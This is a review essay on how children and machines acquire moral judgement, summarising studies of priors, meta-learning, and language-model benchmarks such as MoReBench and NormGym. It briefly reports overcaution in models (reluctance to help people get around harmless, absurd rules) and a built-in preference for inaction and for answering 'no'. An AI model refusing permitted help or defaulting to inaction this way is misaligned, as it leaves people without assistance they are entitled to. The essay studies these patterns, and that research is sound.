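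This is one possible reason why guilt hurts. The comparison with evidence also ruled out the simpler explanation that guilt evolved as a visible sign of good intentions, because guilt has no typical facial expression. Models can help eliminate explanations like this, but they don't show whether the solution came from genes or culture, since a custom of making apologies that require a sacrifice would spread for the same reasons as an emotion. O'Connor thinks both were probably involved, with norms of punishment making guilt useful and guilt making some norms easier to sustain.

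### Four places to put a bias

Builders of a machine can choose its starting state, but they have to decide where in the machine to put it.

Designers can assign a prior to each rule on a list, as Oldenburg and Tan did, and bias the learner towards a rule by raising its prior. In the earlier example of the neighbour's apples, raising the prior from 0.05 to 0.3 would bring the learner to 95% confidence after seven untouched apples instead of ten. People can inspect and change these numbers, but the machine can never learn a rule that isn't on the list. Yang and Piantadosi's model of language learning avoids a fixed list by building its hypotheses from basic operations, with simpler combinations more probable. For morals, someone would still have to choose the basic operations, and much of what the machine could learn would depend on whether they included "intend" and "harm".

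A reward function, such as Byrnes's sympathy and approval rewards, influences which goals the machine pursues. It can work without a list of rules, but it does little to determine how the machine generalises. A loss of approval is consistent with many different rules, just as the father's "no" was when the child hit her brother.

Builders can also put the bias in the architecture, meaning the parts of the machine and how they connect. Sripada and Stich's two mechanisms would be an example, as is Balogh's veto. Architecture is good at preventing things but a poor guide to what a network will learn. The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that neural networks couldn't combine familiar parts in new ways as people do. Lake and Baroni later trained a network to do this with human-like skill, as *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*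 (2025) recounts.

They did so with meta-learning, an outer training loop that searches for a good starting state. It resembles evolution in that each round contains a short lifetime of learning, and the result of that lifetime changes what the next learner starts with. In 2025, Thomas McCoy and Thomas Griffiths used it to try to transfer a Bayesian prior into a neural network:

1. They drew an artificial language at random from Yang and Piantadosi's prior, which favours simple languages.
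2. They trained a copy of the network on examples from that language.
3. They tested the copy on new examples and adjusted the original network's starting weights to reduce the copy's errors.
4. They repeated this 25,000 times.

The finished network learned new languages from few examples and scored close to the Bayesian learner. Tarshish and colleagues (2026) argue in a *Comment* on this work that the network has a favourable starting point but no prior. The prior enters every calculation with Bayes' rule, whereas starting weights affect only where training begins.

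They tested this with a language in which every string is a run of a's followed by the same number of b's. After training on 1,000 strings, none with more than 16 a's, the network scored perfectly on the 25 most frequent strings. But it ended strings correctly only up to 38 a's, and stopped too early on longer ones. The Bayesian learner had found the rule and could handle any length. McCoy and Griffiths had also limited training on each new language to between 6 and 15 passes through the examples. When Well and colleagues trained the network for longer, it increasingly memorised its examples and did worse on new ones, most clearly in languages with many possible strings.

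In a more favourable result, a network trained on only ten strings, each with at most four a's, handled strings with up to 51. Something in its starting state clearly helped it to generalise. But after training on 100,000 strings it managed only up to 45, so more evidence didn't bring it closer to the rule. A machine that acquired its moral dispositions this way and then went on learning for years might gradually lose them.

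Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025) make the related point in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors* that meta-learning may well give a network some prior, but which one depends on the network's architecture, and it need not be the one the researchers intended. In *Amortising Inference and Meta-Learning Priors in Neural Networks*, Rochussen and Fortuin (2026) learn a probability distribution over a network's weights from a collection of datasets. This answers the objection that a single starting point isn't a prior, though the collection limits how good the learned prior can be.

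None of these experiments involved morals, and a moral version would need thousands of moral codes to train on. McCoy and Griffiths could generate languages because they already had a prior to draw them from. Somebody would have to write a prior for moral codes, and would again face the problem of choosing the basic operations. The alternative is to keep whichever starting states lead to good results in a simulated society, as Kleiman-Weiner did when he evolved cooperative agents. The builders would then face O'Connor's problem, because they would have selected for behaviour and couldn't tell from behaviour alone whether the machine cared about others or had merely learned that cooperation was in its interest.

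### Evidence that would decide it

Heyes proposes comparing what children know with what they have had the opportunity to learn. For the principle of double effect, researchers could record family life and count how often a child meets harms that differ only in whether they were a means to an end or a side effect. If children draw the distinction before they have met enough such cases for any general learner to find it, the starting state must be fairly rich. Lopez and Nichols have shown that an ideal learner might need little evidence, so researchers would have to use a model, not intuition, to estimate how many cases are enough.

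Differences between families and societies should also help show how much is built in. If children learn to think in rules from what adults say about conduct, those who hear more of this talk should reason about norms earlier, whereas if they inherit the capacity, the age at which they start should vary much less. These explanations are hard to separate by comparing families, because parents who talk a lot about rules also pass on their genes. An experiment that gave some children extra conversation about rules would be more convincing.

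Dale's biases need a different test. Researchers could teach young children two invented norms with equally good evidence, one that fits a supposed bias and one that goes against it. If the children learn both equally fast, the bias probably doesn't exist. Testing adults would be less useful, because they may have formed overhypotheses from the rules they grew up with. Researchers could also make the infant studies more informative by running the ball story in many laboratories at several ages and checking that the babies understood what each rabbit did.

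Researchers can use machines to test directly whether moral learning needs much built in. They could train a general-purpose network on roughly what one child sees and hears, then ask it about harms, promises and sharing that were not in the training data. If it judged these cases as children do, little would have to be built in, in principle, though children might still start with more. A failure would be harder to interpret, since the network might just be a poor learner. Researchers could then add one bias at a time, a sympathy reward in one run and a preference for act-based rules in another, to see which made the network's judgments match children's.

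## Whether language models trained on text make a model of moral learning unnecessary

Language models are the closest thing so far to an experiment of this kind, though they learn from very different material than children do. Their developers train a general-purpose network on far more text than any child could read, without first building in a moral grammar, a list of principles or a circuit for sympathy. If the network still judges moral questions well, people who build machines may not need any of the models described so far.

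Zhu and Lazar (2026) write in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that, until recently, people widely believed moral understanding would have to come from a theory programmed by hand, from values inferred from people's choices, or perhaps from some undiscovered equivalent of human moral learning. They say that training on internet text, followed by tuning on instructions and human feedback, then proved enough for "at least a certain kind and degree of moral reasoning".

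### What models have picked up from text

As late as 2021, machines seemed to need explicit moral training. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) trained a language model called Delphi on a large collection of people's moral judgements. Delphi could tell that helping a friend is good but helping a friend spread fake news is not, while models without this training often judged badly. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, the philosopher Lazar recalls that until about mid-2022 the idea of a morally competent machine was fanciful. Lazar now thinks that current systems probably reason about morals better than the median person.

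Language models can also predict how people judge everyday behaviour. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) used 555 Americans' ratings of how appropriate it is to do things like cry on a bus or laugh at a job interview. Across 555 combinations of behaviour and place, GPT-4.5's predictions were closer to the average ratings than any participant's own ratings were. Three later models were each more accurate than at least 96% of the participants.

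The comparison favours the models, because the researchers asked them to predict the average rating, whereas the participants gave their own ratings. Even so, GPT-4.5's predictions accounted for 89% of the variation in the average ratings. It must have learned a lot about what Americans expect of each other without any direct experience of everyday situations such as riding a bus.

### Marking the philosophers' homework

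Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *MoReBench*. They collected 1,000 moral dilemmas, and 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote a marking scheme for each, listing at least 20 things that a good analysis should include or avoid, weighted from −3 to 3. Another language model checks which of these an answer includes. By this measure, even the best models fell well short of full marks.

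Zhu and Lazar object that the philosophers and the models did different tasks. The philosophers wrote rubrics listing everything worth considering, while the models wrote an analysis, which has to follow one line of thought and leave things out. So Zhu and Lazar had models write rubrics for 100 of the dilemmas and measured how much of the philosophers' rubrics the models' rubrics covered.

| Model | Captured by the model's rubric | Captured by its open answer |
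|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5% |

They also blame the wording of the philosophers' criteria. Some criteria combined several demands, such as a solution that is both "suitable and humane". Others fitted only one line of argument, although the philosophers had been told to list points that most good answers would make. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed all 11,450 criteria in the public half of the test and rewrote 44% of them to be more general. The average score of 13 models then rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

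The rubric-writing result is good evidence that models know which considerations matter, but poor evidence that they can weigh them, because a model can list every consideration without deciding between them. Llama 3.2 3B, a tiny model by current standards, captured 81% of the philosophers' content but wrote much weaker analyses. Zhu and Lazar make a similar distinction between having moral knowledge and organising it, and they accept that rubrics can't check whether a recommendation follows from the argument.

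The rewritten test has a different problem, which is that Gemma 3 4B, another very small model, scored 89.0 on it, almost as high as GPT-5.4 at 89.9. Either moral analysis is so easy that model size hardly matters, or the test is now too lenient to distinguish good reasoning from mediocre reasoning. Language models also rewrote the test, and they may have shifted the criteria towards what language models tend to write.

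Zhu and Lazar's best point is that nobody can interpret a score of 60 or 70 without knowing how people would do. *MoReBench* contains a partial comparison. Expert philosophers wrote careful analyses of 30 dilemmas, about 500 words each, and a second group argued for the opposite conclusions. The two groups averaged 0.53 and 0.55. If that means 53 and 55 out of 100, the strongest models beat the philosophers. But the published formula gives scores from −1 to 1, and 0.53 on that scale is about 77 out of 100, which would put the philosophers a little ahead. A score of 70 doesn't look like a failure on either reading.

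A model that reasons well about individual dilemmas may still make judgements that are inconsistent with each other. Lazar and colleagues tested this by writing seven versions of each of 100 statements, from weak to strong, as one might vary how many people a donation helps. A model with coherent values should choose the stronger versions more often when the alternative stays the same. The best models scored between 70% and 80% on this test, and a model without tuning scored 10%. In another of Lazar's studies, models were reluctant to help people get around unjust or absurd rules, even when helping would harm nobody. He attributes this to tuning rather than a lack of ability. He also distinguishes knowing the right action from being disposed to take it, and notes that his group has mostly tested the former.

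### Fifty rules that nobody has written about

A model can answer a *MoReBench* dilemma by drawing on what people have written about similar ones. It can't do that with a rule that some small group has made up. *NormGym*, which Hadfield, Tianmin Shu and colleagues built to test this, has 50 such rules of four kinds:

- Access, with 12 rules, such as never leaving by the left door.
- Procedure, with 11, such as moving only on even-numbered turns.
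- Coordination, with 16, all about the shape of the queue at a counter, which may have to zigzag.
- Allocation, with 11, such as which seats people in orange shirts may take.

The tested model controls a newcomer in a simulated café with several other agents. The newcomer has errands, such as reaching the counter and then leaving by a certain door. It can walk anywhere, but whenever any agent breaks the hidden rule, a red cross visible to everyone appears on that agent for one step. The model has 200 steps to work out the rule, and at each step it records its best guess and how confident it is.

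It then carries its last guess into six new episodes, three in the café and three in another place such as a bank or a library. The researchers designed these so that taking the shortest route would break the rule. Joint success means finishing both errands without breaking the rule.

| | Joint success, café | Joint success, new place | Errands completed, café |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% | 95.7% |
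| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% | 90.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the rule | 90.7% | 88.7% | 99.7% |

The last row shows that GPT-5.6 Sol can usually follow these rules once it knows them, so most of its difficulty is in finding them. Performance dropped only slightly in a new place, which suggests that models that found a rule had learned more than a route through the café.

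Text training still helped a lot, even with rules that appear in no text. The researchers also trained networks from scratch by trial and error, with a million steps for each rule instead of 200. The better of the two designs reached a joint success of 12.7%. These networks had learned to complete nearly all their errands in the café when there were no penalties, but with penalties they stood still more than half the time, presumably because standing still rarely breaks a rule.

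### Learning only from one's own mistakes

The models' guesses improved most after their own violations, less after they saw others break the rule, and hardly at all after they saw others behave correctly. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol inferred that agents must keep their distance from members of other groups. Between steps 40 and 96, other agents made 173 moves that broke this imaginary rule, and none of those moves got a red cross. The model dropped the rule only when it received a penalty itself.

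A Bayesian learner like Oldenburg and Tan's would have handled this evidence differently. In *NormGym* a cross follows every violation, so a learner that knew this would have rejected the proposed rule after the first unpunished move. If it believed instead that the community overlooked half of all violations, each unpunished move would halve the odds in favour of the rule, and ten would reduce them by a factor of 1,024.

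Models also invented extra rules. Of the rules in Claude Opus 5's final guesses, 43% had no basis in the true norm, and another 29% only restated its instructions. For one queue, it correctly worked out how people lined up but also invented an exit route and some forbidden areas. Oldenburg and Tan's newcomer had a similar weakness, so any learner that has to interpret a lot of unexplained behaviour may be prone to inferring false rules.

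To see whether practice would help, the researchers fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 of the rules and tested it on the other 17. The most successful training combined two exercises, choosing a permitted action and judging whether someone else's move broke the rule. It raised joint success from 0 to 13.7% (about 7 of 51 episodes). The model got much better at the exercises themselves. On rules it had never seen, its accuracy at judging other agents' moves rose from 53.4% to 83.6%, where chance is 50%. But in the full test it hardly revised its guesses after watching others. A larger model might have combined the two skills, so the experiment doesn't rule out training as a remedy.

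### How hard the test is for people

The researchers' human score of 88%, which makes the models look poor, records the best performance anyone achieved on each rule. Fifty people tried two rules each from a set of 25, so about four people attempted each rule, and at least one person succeeded on 22 of the 25. If everyone had the same 41% chance on every rule, the best of four attempts would also succeed about 88% of the time. A typical person might therefore do worse than Claude Opus 5. The score does show that people can solve the tasks, which is all the researchers wanted to show.

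The models may also have neglected other agents' mistakes partly because of how the test stores memories. Each model saw a record of its last ten steps, plus up to five earlier steps at which it had received a penalty. The record included the other agents' positions but not their penalties. A model's own violation was also described in words, while another agent's appeared only as a cross in the picture, and the cross disappeared a step later.

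Memory can't be the whole explanation, though. Others broke GPT-5.6 Sol's imaginary rule so often that its ten-step record would have contained about thirty violations at any time, but it failed to use that evidence.

These results seem to weaken an earlier doubt about whether language models can tell norms from habits. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues found that the models they tested, most of them small, copied unenforced habits along with norms, whereas children copy pointless actions selectively, and less when copying has a downside. *NormGym* retested GPT-5.6 Sol on eight rules it had solved perfectly, this time giving all the other agents an irrelevant habit, such as pausing after each move. The model still succeeded every time on six of the eight and never mistook the habit for the rule. Because the test used only rules the model was best at, it may be worse at telling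 habits from rules in harder cases.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models that *NormGym* did not test. The 55% score is best read as one model's result in autumn 2026. The tests described next, which use the medium language models handle best, also suggest that norm learning improves as models get stronger.

### Fitting in with a group chat

*SCENE* (Jacniacki and Bilski, 2026) puts language models into simulated group chats with unwritten rules, such as answering bad news with a dark joke instead of sympathy. When a model broke the rule, the other members ignored it, mocked it or told it off. Claude Opus 4.7 apologised or changed course after about 84% of these sanctions, compared with 58% for the weakest of the six models. Models detected direct rebukes more reliably than mockery. Only the two strongest models showed a correlation between seeing more examples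 of the rule before the first mistake and making fewer mistakes afterwards.

An apology doesn't prove that a model has worked out the rule, and all six models had habits that were hard to change. They complied 99% of the time when a group preferred informal address, but only 64% when it preferred formal address. Much of what looks like adapting to a group may be coincidence, because the group happens to prefer the model's usual manner.

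*LoSoNA* (Winiarek, Bilski and Jacniacki, 2026) reduced this kind of luck by discarding scenarios in which another model complied without seeing any examples. Claude Fable 5 followed the hidden rule in 47.4% of the 38 that remained. When its instructions mentioned that the group might have a norm, this rose to 81.6%. Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 36.8% to 84.2%, but GPT-5.5 barely changed. At least two of the models could therefore infer many of the rules, but often didn't look for them without that hint.

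The lack of a hint can't explain the failures in *NormGym*, because its instructions told models to infer the norm. Yet Gemini 3.1 Pro, which did very well in chat when given a hint, scored only 24% there. The most likely reason is that people have written about groups that dislike gushing sympathy, but hardly anyone has written about cafés where the queue must zigzag. *NormGym* also requires reading pictures and tracking many agents for 200 steps. The chat results call for some caution, because all three researchers work for a company, Humalike, and a Gemini model did the marking in both studies.

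### Is reading a form of social learning?

Training on text is largely social learning, because novels, advice columns and court reports describe what people did and how others reacted. Strimling and colleagues conclude that language is a remarkably rich store of cultural knowledge. The success of language models therefore lends some support to the idea that people acquire norms from each other.

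The success of language models counts for less in the dispute over innate rules. Fu cites these models as evidence against a specialised moral faculty, and they do show that a general learner can pick up subtle moral distinctions from enough data. But people wrote the data. If humans condemn pushing a man off a bridge because of an innate rule, a network can learn that condemnation from what they write online without having the rule built in. Children also get far less explicit discussion of principles than a network trained on moral philosophy, so the network's success doesn't show what a child could learn from the evidence children get.

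The most obvious thing missing when a model learns norms from text is other people's reactions. A child who grabs a toy sees that someone is upset, but a network learning to predict text does nothing that could please or offend anyone. Tuning partly fills this gap by rewarding answers that people prefer, much as approval trains a child on the reward-learning view. But this approval comes from a company's raters or written principles, and the model is then used in thousands of communities with different rules. Those rules also change, and Wynn and colleagues argue that any method that aims at a fixed target during training will miss norms that shift faster than developers retrain.

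A model trained on text also has no attachment to a caregiver. In Kleiman-Weiner's account, a child decides whose values to adopt by how much she values the people who hold them. Training a network to predict text doesn't favour a saint's values over a demagogue's, because the network has to predict both. Lazar asks why models learn good moral reasoning from data that contain so much bad reasoning. On the theory he favours, an untuned model is a mixture of very many possible characters, and tuning brings one of them forward. The low coherence of the untuned model fits this theory. If it is right, developers have the role that attachment has for a child, and their choice of character matters as much as the choice of a first attachment would in a machine that learned as Kleiman-Weiner describes.

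What people write is also an unrepresentative sample of what they do. GPT-4.5 predicted that Americans would rate reading in church 2.7 out of 9, but they rated it 6.4. For waving to a friend in one's own room, it predicted 3.0 and they gave 7.7. The church error may arise because congregations read from hymn books every week but people rarely think to mention it. Nichols's learner faced the same problem of biased examples, because adults point out only some violations. Different companies' models made similar errors, so using several of them would not correct the problem.

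### Adding a learner to a reader

These gaps are a reason to combine the two approaches. Wynn and colleagues compared newcomers that only remembered past debates with newcomers that also had a component for inferring the community's norm. Those with memory alone largely failed to follow the norms, even when they ran on a strong model. Adding the component helped considerably, though unevenly.

A Bayesian rule learner could serve as such a component. Its main weakness is that somebody has to write the list of possible rules. A language model could propose them from what it has read about how people organise cafés and queues, and the Bayesian learner would count who did what without penalty. This could have helped GPT-5.6 Sol, which overlooked 173 moves. But a model with a notebook and the ability to run its own programs might do the counting unaided, and *NormGym* gave its models neither.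 The test therefore shows that something has to keep track of the evidence, but it doesn't show that engineers need a theory of how humans learn.

Psychologists would still need a model of moral learning even if a language model passed every test. They want to know why a four-year-old who has heard mostly "no" and "don't" thinks that hitting would be wrong even if adults allowed it. If a language model trained on millions of explanations of why hitting is wrong gives the same verdict, that doesn't explain the child's judgement. The language model could help if researchers limited its training text to what a child hears and checked which judgements disappeared.

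## What would count as reproducing human moral judgement

A language model can give the same verdict as a four-year-old and have little else in common with her, so whether it has reproduced her judgement depends on how much has to match. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar argue that existing evaluations mostly check whether models agree with people on carefully chosen cases. Researchers have also proposed stricter standards, up to learning morals the way a child does, but a machine that meets a stricter standard can still fail an easier one.

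### Matching verdicts

In the simplest test, people and a machine rate the same acts. Researchers often report the correlation, which measures how closely the two sets of ratings rise and fall together. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) describes a well-known 2023 study in which Dillion and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rate 464 scenarios, from yelling at a waiter to seriously harming someone. Its ratings correlated with people's at 0.95.

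A model can disagree with people a lot even when their ratings correlate that highly. Suppose both rate five acts from 1 (very wrong) to 5 (fine).

| Act | People | Model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The correlation between the model's ratings and people's ratings is 1, because the model's rating is always 2.5 plus half of people's rating. Yet the ratings differ by 1 point on average. If a machine were allowed to do anything rated 3 or higher, it could do only C, D and E under people's ratings, but all five acts under the model's, including the one people consider worst.

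One measure that detects this is the concordance correlation, which divides twice the covariance by the sum of the two variances and the squared difference between the means. Here it is 2 × 1 / (2 + 0.5 + 1), or 0.57.

Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) summarises work by Matthew Grizzard and colleagues, who compared two OpenAI models' ratings of 60 situations with the average ratings of 940 people. The correlations were high, but the models' ratings clearly differed from people's in 52 of the 60 situations. The models rated good and neutral acts as better than people did, and bad acts as worse. One model used only nine different scores and the other 16, while the human averages took 57 different values. Some of this contrast is expected, because an average over many people can fall almost anywhere on a scale. But the models also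 gave identical scores to situations that people saw as very different.

Both models are old. Most of the newer GPT-4.5's predictions about everyday American norms were close to people's ratings, so a recent model is more likely to fail this standard by making a few large errors, like the one about reading in church, than by being wrong everywhere.

### Matching how much people disagree

An average rating of 3 out of 5 may mean that everyone thinks an act is middling, or that half think it fine and half think it appalling. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested whether models reproduce such splits. They took 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, and reworded them so that models would not recognise the forum. The dilemmas had 51,776 human verdicts, an average of 32 each. The researchers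 asked each model about a dilemma as many times as people had judged it, then compared the model's share of "acceptable" verdicts with the human share.

The shares differed by 0.25 on average for the best GPT models and 0.28 for the Claude models. Pooling the answers of several models reduced the difference to 0.22. The shares matched well when at least nine in ten people agreed, but when people split almost evenly, the gap for the GPT models was about 0.34. In those cases, even the best models often kept giving the same verdict, usually "acceptable".

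Some of this decline comes from how the error is calculated. A model that always gives the majority verdict will be off by 0.05 when 95% of people agree and by 0.45 when 55% do, even if it handles both cases equally well. Two random groups of 32 people would also differ by chance, by about 0.10 on average on an evenly split dilemma, so 0.10 is a fairer benchmark than zero, though a gap of 0.34 is still far above it.

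The models also gave a narrower range of reasons. Their ten most common values made up 81.6% of the values they mentioned, compared with 35.2% for people's ten most common. Autonomy accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. When Russo and colleagues prompted models with sets of values that people tend to raise on the topic, the match with human verdicts improved by 64%.

It's odd to expect this spread from a single judge. A person who answered the same question 32 times would probably repeat herself, and nobody would say she had failed to reproduce human judgement. The standard is better suited to models of a population, such as the one Kim and colleagues fitted to the Moral Machine data, which gives each person different weights. A machine that advises people does need to identify when they disagree, but it can report the disagreement to the user instead of giving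 different users different verdicts at random.

### Sharing people's distinctions and mistakes

Two judges can agree on most cases and still draw different distinctions. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) tested for omission bias, a preference for doing nothing over acting that is closely related to the doing/allowing distinction people are known to draw. They gave 22 dilemmas to 285 Americans and several language models. In the 13 dilemmas that set a moral rule against costs and benefits, the models favoured inaction more than people did. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, adds that the models did so whether or not acting would break a moral rule, which looks more like a preference for leaving things alone than a view about causing harm.

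A second experiment, with 474 people, showed that most of the models tended to answer "no" however the question was worded, a bias that people didn't have. Separating this from omission bias requires two versions of each question. Suppose a model answers "no" to "Should she report him?" 80% of the time, and "no" to "Should she keep quiet?" 40% of the time. It recommends reporting him in 20% of answers to the first question and 40% of answers to the second. The average of 30% shows a preference for inaction, and the gap of 20 points shows a preference for the word "no".

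Both biases reappeared in a third experiment, which used everyday dilemmas from Reddit. Cheung told 404 Media that the yes–no bias was a surprise because people don't show it. A machine can therefore fail this standard by missing a distinction that people draw, exaggerating a human bias, or showing a bias that people don't have.

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested what makes people and models change their verdicts. In one of their dilemmas, the only way to save some hostages is to kill a gang's leader. They altered such stories by spelling out the benefits of breaking the rule, describing the suffering vividly, or making the victims the reader's own family. The table shows how these changes affected 132 people, who judged 20 scenarios.

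| Change to the story | Rise in people's willingness to break the rule |
|---|---|
| Victims are family | 12.2 points |
| Vivid suffering | 10.5 points |
| Benefits spelled out | 8.3 points |

Nearly all of the 22 models also became more likely to break the rule, but the benefits had the strongest effect on most of them. In Kleiman-Weiner's terms, a model could match people's judgements about strangers and still give too little weight to kin.

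A model's agreement with people on the original stories was a poor predictor of whether its verdicts would change as theirs did when the stories were altered. GPT-4o mini matched people's verdicts on 65% of the original stories, and a small model called OpenHermes matched them on only 35%. Yet when the researchers added benefits or suffering to the same stories, OpenHermes's verdicts changed more like people's. Its correlations with the changes in people's verdicts were 0.52 for added benefits and 0.61 for added suffering, compared with 0.40 and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. This ranking is uncertain, because with 20 scenarios a correlation below about 0.45 could easily be chance. But the result illustrates why a test should include altered versions of a story as well as the original.

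### Stability when irrelevant details change

A verdict shouldn't depend on morally irrelevant details. For example, deceit is no more acceptable on a Monday than on a Tuesday (UAB Reporter, 2026). Language models have often failed tests of this. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that trivial changes of format could alter the models' verdicts.

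In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) placed brief, unrelated stories before moral questions. A pleasant story might describe a picnic, a neutral one getting ready for work, and an unpleasant one a foul smell. They tested three small models and GPT-4.1. In dilemmas without a clear answer, the stories shifted the probability of choosing an action by an average of 10 to 21 points.

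The largest effects came from the small models. In clear-cut cases, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run, Llama 3.2 3B was about 30 percentage points less likely to choose the moral action after an unpleasant story than with no story. But compared with a neutral story, an unpleasant one lowered that probability by at most 9 points in any model, so much of the drop must have come from the extra text rather than its mood. Mood mattered more when the models judged other people's everyday behaviour. After an unpleasant story, Gemma 3 4B was 48 points more likely to call an act wrong than with no story, and 53 points more likely than after a neutral one.

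Larger models did better on a related test. Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, asked eight recent models to list the morally relevant features of 1,000 short cases. They then added Shaw's stories, irrelevant details or an unrelated chat, and measured how similar in meaning the new lists were to the old. Average similarity was between 0.80 and 0.86, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for lists from unrelated cases. The models often listed more or fewer features, but the content of the lists stayed much the same. A much smaller model sometimes scored no higher than lists for unrelated cases would, so the measure can detect failure.

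Kilov and colleagues point out that a model could score perfectly by giving the same generic list every time. Their comparison would catch an extreme case, because such a model's lists for unrelated cases would be just as similar. A more serious limit is that listing the right features doesn't guarantee a steady verdict. Shaw's models had to choose a letter immediately, while Kilov's could reason at length and didn't have to decide anything. The two results are therefore compatible, and neither shows how steady a strong model's decisions would be among distractions.

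Making a model's moral judgements more stable can also make them less like people's. Shaw and colleagues cite experiments in which people were more helpful near the smell of cinnamon rolls and less helpful near a noisy lawnmower. Critics dispute such experiments, but if the effects are real, an accurate model of human judgement should show them too. Someone who wants a machine to allocate hospital beds would prefer that its judgements not vary in this way.

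### The moral Turing test

In Turing's imitation game, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. A moral version asks people to compare moral judgements and the reasons given for them. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues showed people ten pairs of answers about whether and why certain acts were wrong, with one answer in each pair from a university student and the other from GPT-4. People rated GPT-4's answers more highly, but they could tell which came from a machine.

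GPT-4 therefore failed the test even though its answers seemed better. Aharoni and colleagues suggest that the task may have been too simple, and that people with training in ethics would be harder to beat than students. *A moral Turing test*, a later study, asked 153 people whether answers to moral dilemmas came from a person or from one of two early GPT models. The models' answers showed the familiar difference between the switch and footbridge cases, so a judge could not spot the machine by looking for a lack of that difference.

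*Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* objects that people may have preferred GPT-4's answers for their style. Researchers could have a model rewrite the human answers, or a person rewrite the model's, so that both sound alike. But a judge would still see only the finished answer, so a machine could pass by copying what thoughtful people write, without being able to handle a case they had never discussed. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, note that Turing himself didn't establish that passing his imitation game was enough to prove thought.

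### Judging for the right reasons

*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) compares moral judgement with arithmetic. Many people believe that dividing a number always makes it smaller. A program that perfectly predicted people's answers would repeat this mistake, so it would be an excellent model of people but bad at arithmetic.

Moral performance means producing acceptable verdicts, and moral competence is the capacity to produce them for the right reasons. In a 2026 paper in *Nature*, Haas and colleagues argued that existing tests measure only performance. One of them, Joshua May, the philosopher who reviewed Nichols's book, told UAB Reporter that a model can perform well without understanding. The distinction has practical consequences, because a machine that responds to the right reasons is more likely to cope with cases nobody tested. The paper describes three obstacles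 to measuring competence:

- The facsimile problem is that a model may be repeating patterns from its training data instead of reasoning about the case. Haas and colleagues recommend cases it can't have seen, and offer a puzzle about artificial insemination in which a father becomes his own half-brother.
- Moral multidimensionality means that many considerations interact. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but not when planning a surprise party. A test should therefore vary relevant and irrelevant details and check that only the relevant ones change the verdict.
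- Pluralism, as Freire and colleagues explain it, means that a model can answer from several incompatible moral standpoints, so a good answer now doesn't show which standpoint it will take next time.

UAB Reporter describes pluralism as the variation in moral standards between cultures, which calls for tests designed for each culture. A machine may reasonably judge differently in Lagos and Oslo, as long as the difference comes from the place and not from how the question is phrased.

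Kilov and colleagues broke competence down into five abilities: spotting the morally relevant features of a case, weighing them, explaining why they matter, reaching an overall judgement, and recognising what further information is needed. They collected answers from six models and from members of the public, and had about 590 people choose the better of two answers on each ability. From these choices they estimated a score β for each source. The probability that people will prefer source i to source j is

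P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(βᵢ − βⱼ)))

The public's score is fixed at 0. The first experiment used 12 published cases, and none of the models did significantly worse than the public on any ability. For the second experiment, the researchers wrote 12 new cases that buried the relevant facts among irrelevant ones. The table shows how well two models spotted relevant features, and converts each score into the model's chance of beating the human answer.

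| | Published cases | New, cluttered cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | no significant difference from 50% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |

Kilov and colleagues call this a striking reversal. Three of the six models did significantly worse than people at spotting features in the new cases, but even the weakest, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, won about two comparisons in five. The human answers also had an advantage, because the researchers used the best of several human answers for each case but only the first answer from each model. Professional philosophers did no better than the public. Either their training doesn't help with such cases, or the people who compared the answers couldn't see that it did.

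Any such comparison needs people to say what a good reason is, and they disagree. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, therefore propose testing four conditions that they think a machine should meet whatever its values are:

- Verdict stability: rewording a case doesn't change the verdict.
- Monotonicity: as a single stake rises, such as the harm from a chemical spill, the verdict may change once but doesn't swing back and forth.
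- Decisiveness: the verdict isn't close to a coin toss when the same case is repeated.
- Pareto viability: the machine never picks an option when everyone affected prefers another that the relevant authorities permit.

Nine leading models acted as agents in three simulated jobs. In one, the agent detects a chemical leak but has instructions to wait for legal review. Each situation came in five wordings and at five levels of severity, and every model faced the ambiguous version of each combination 100 times.

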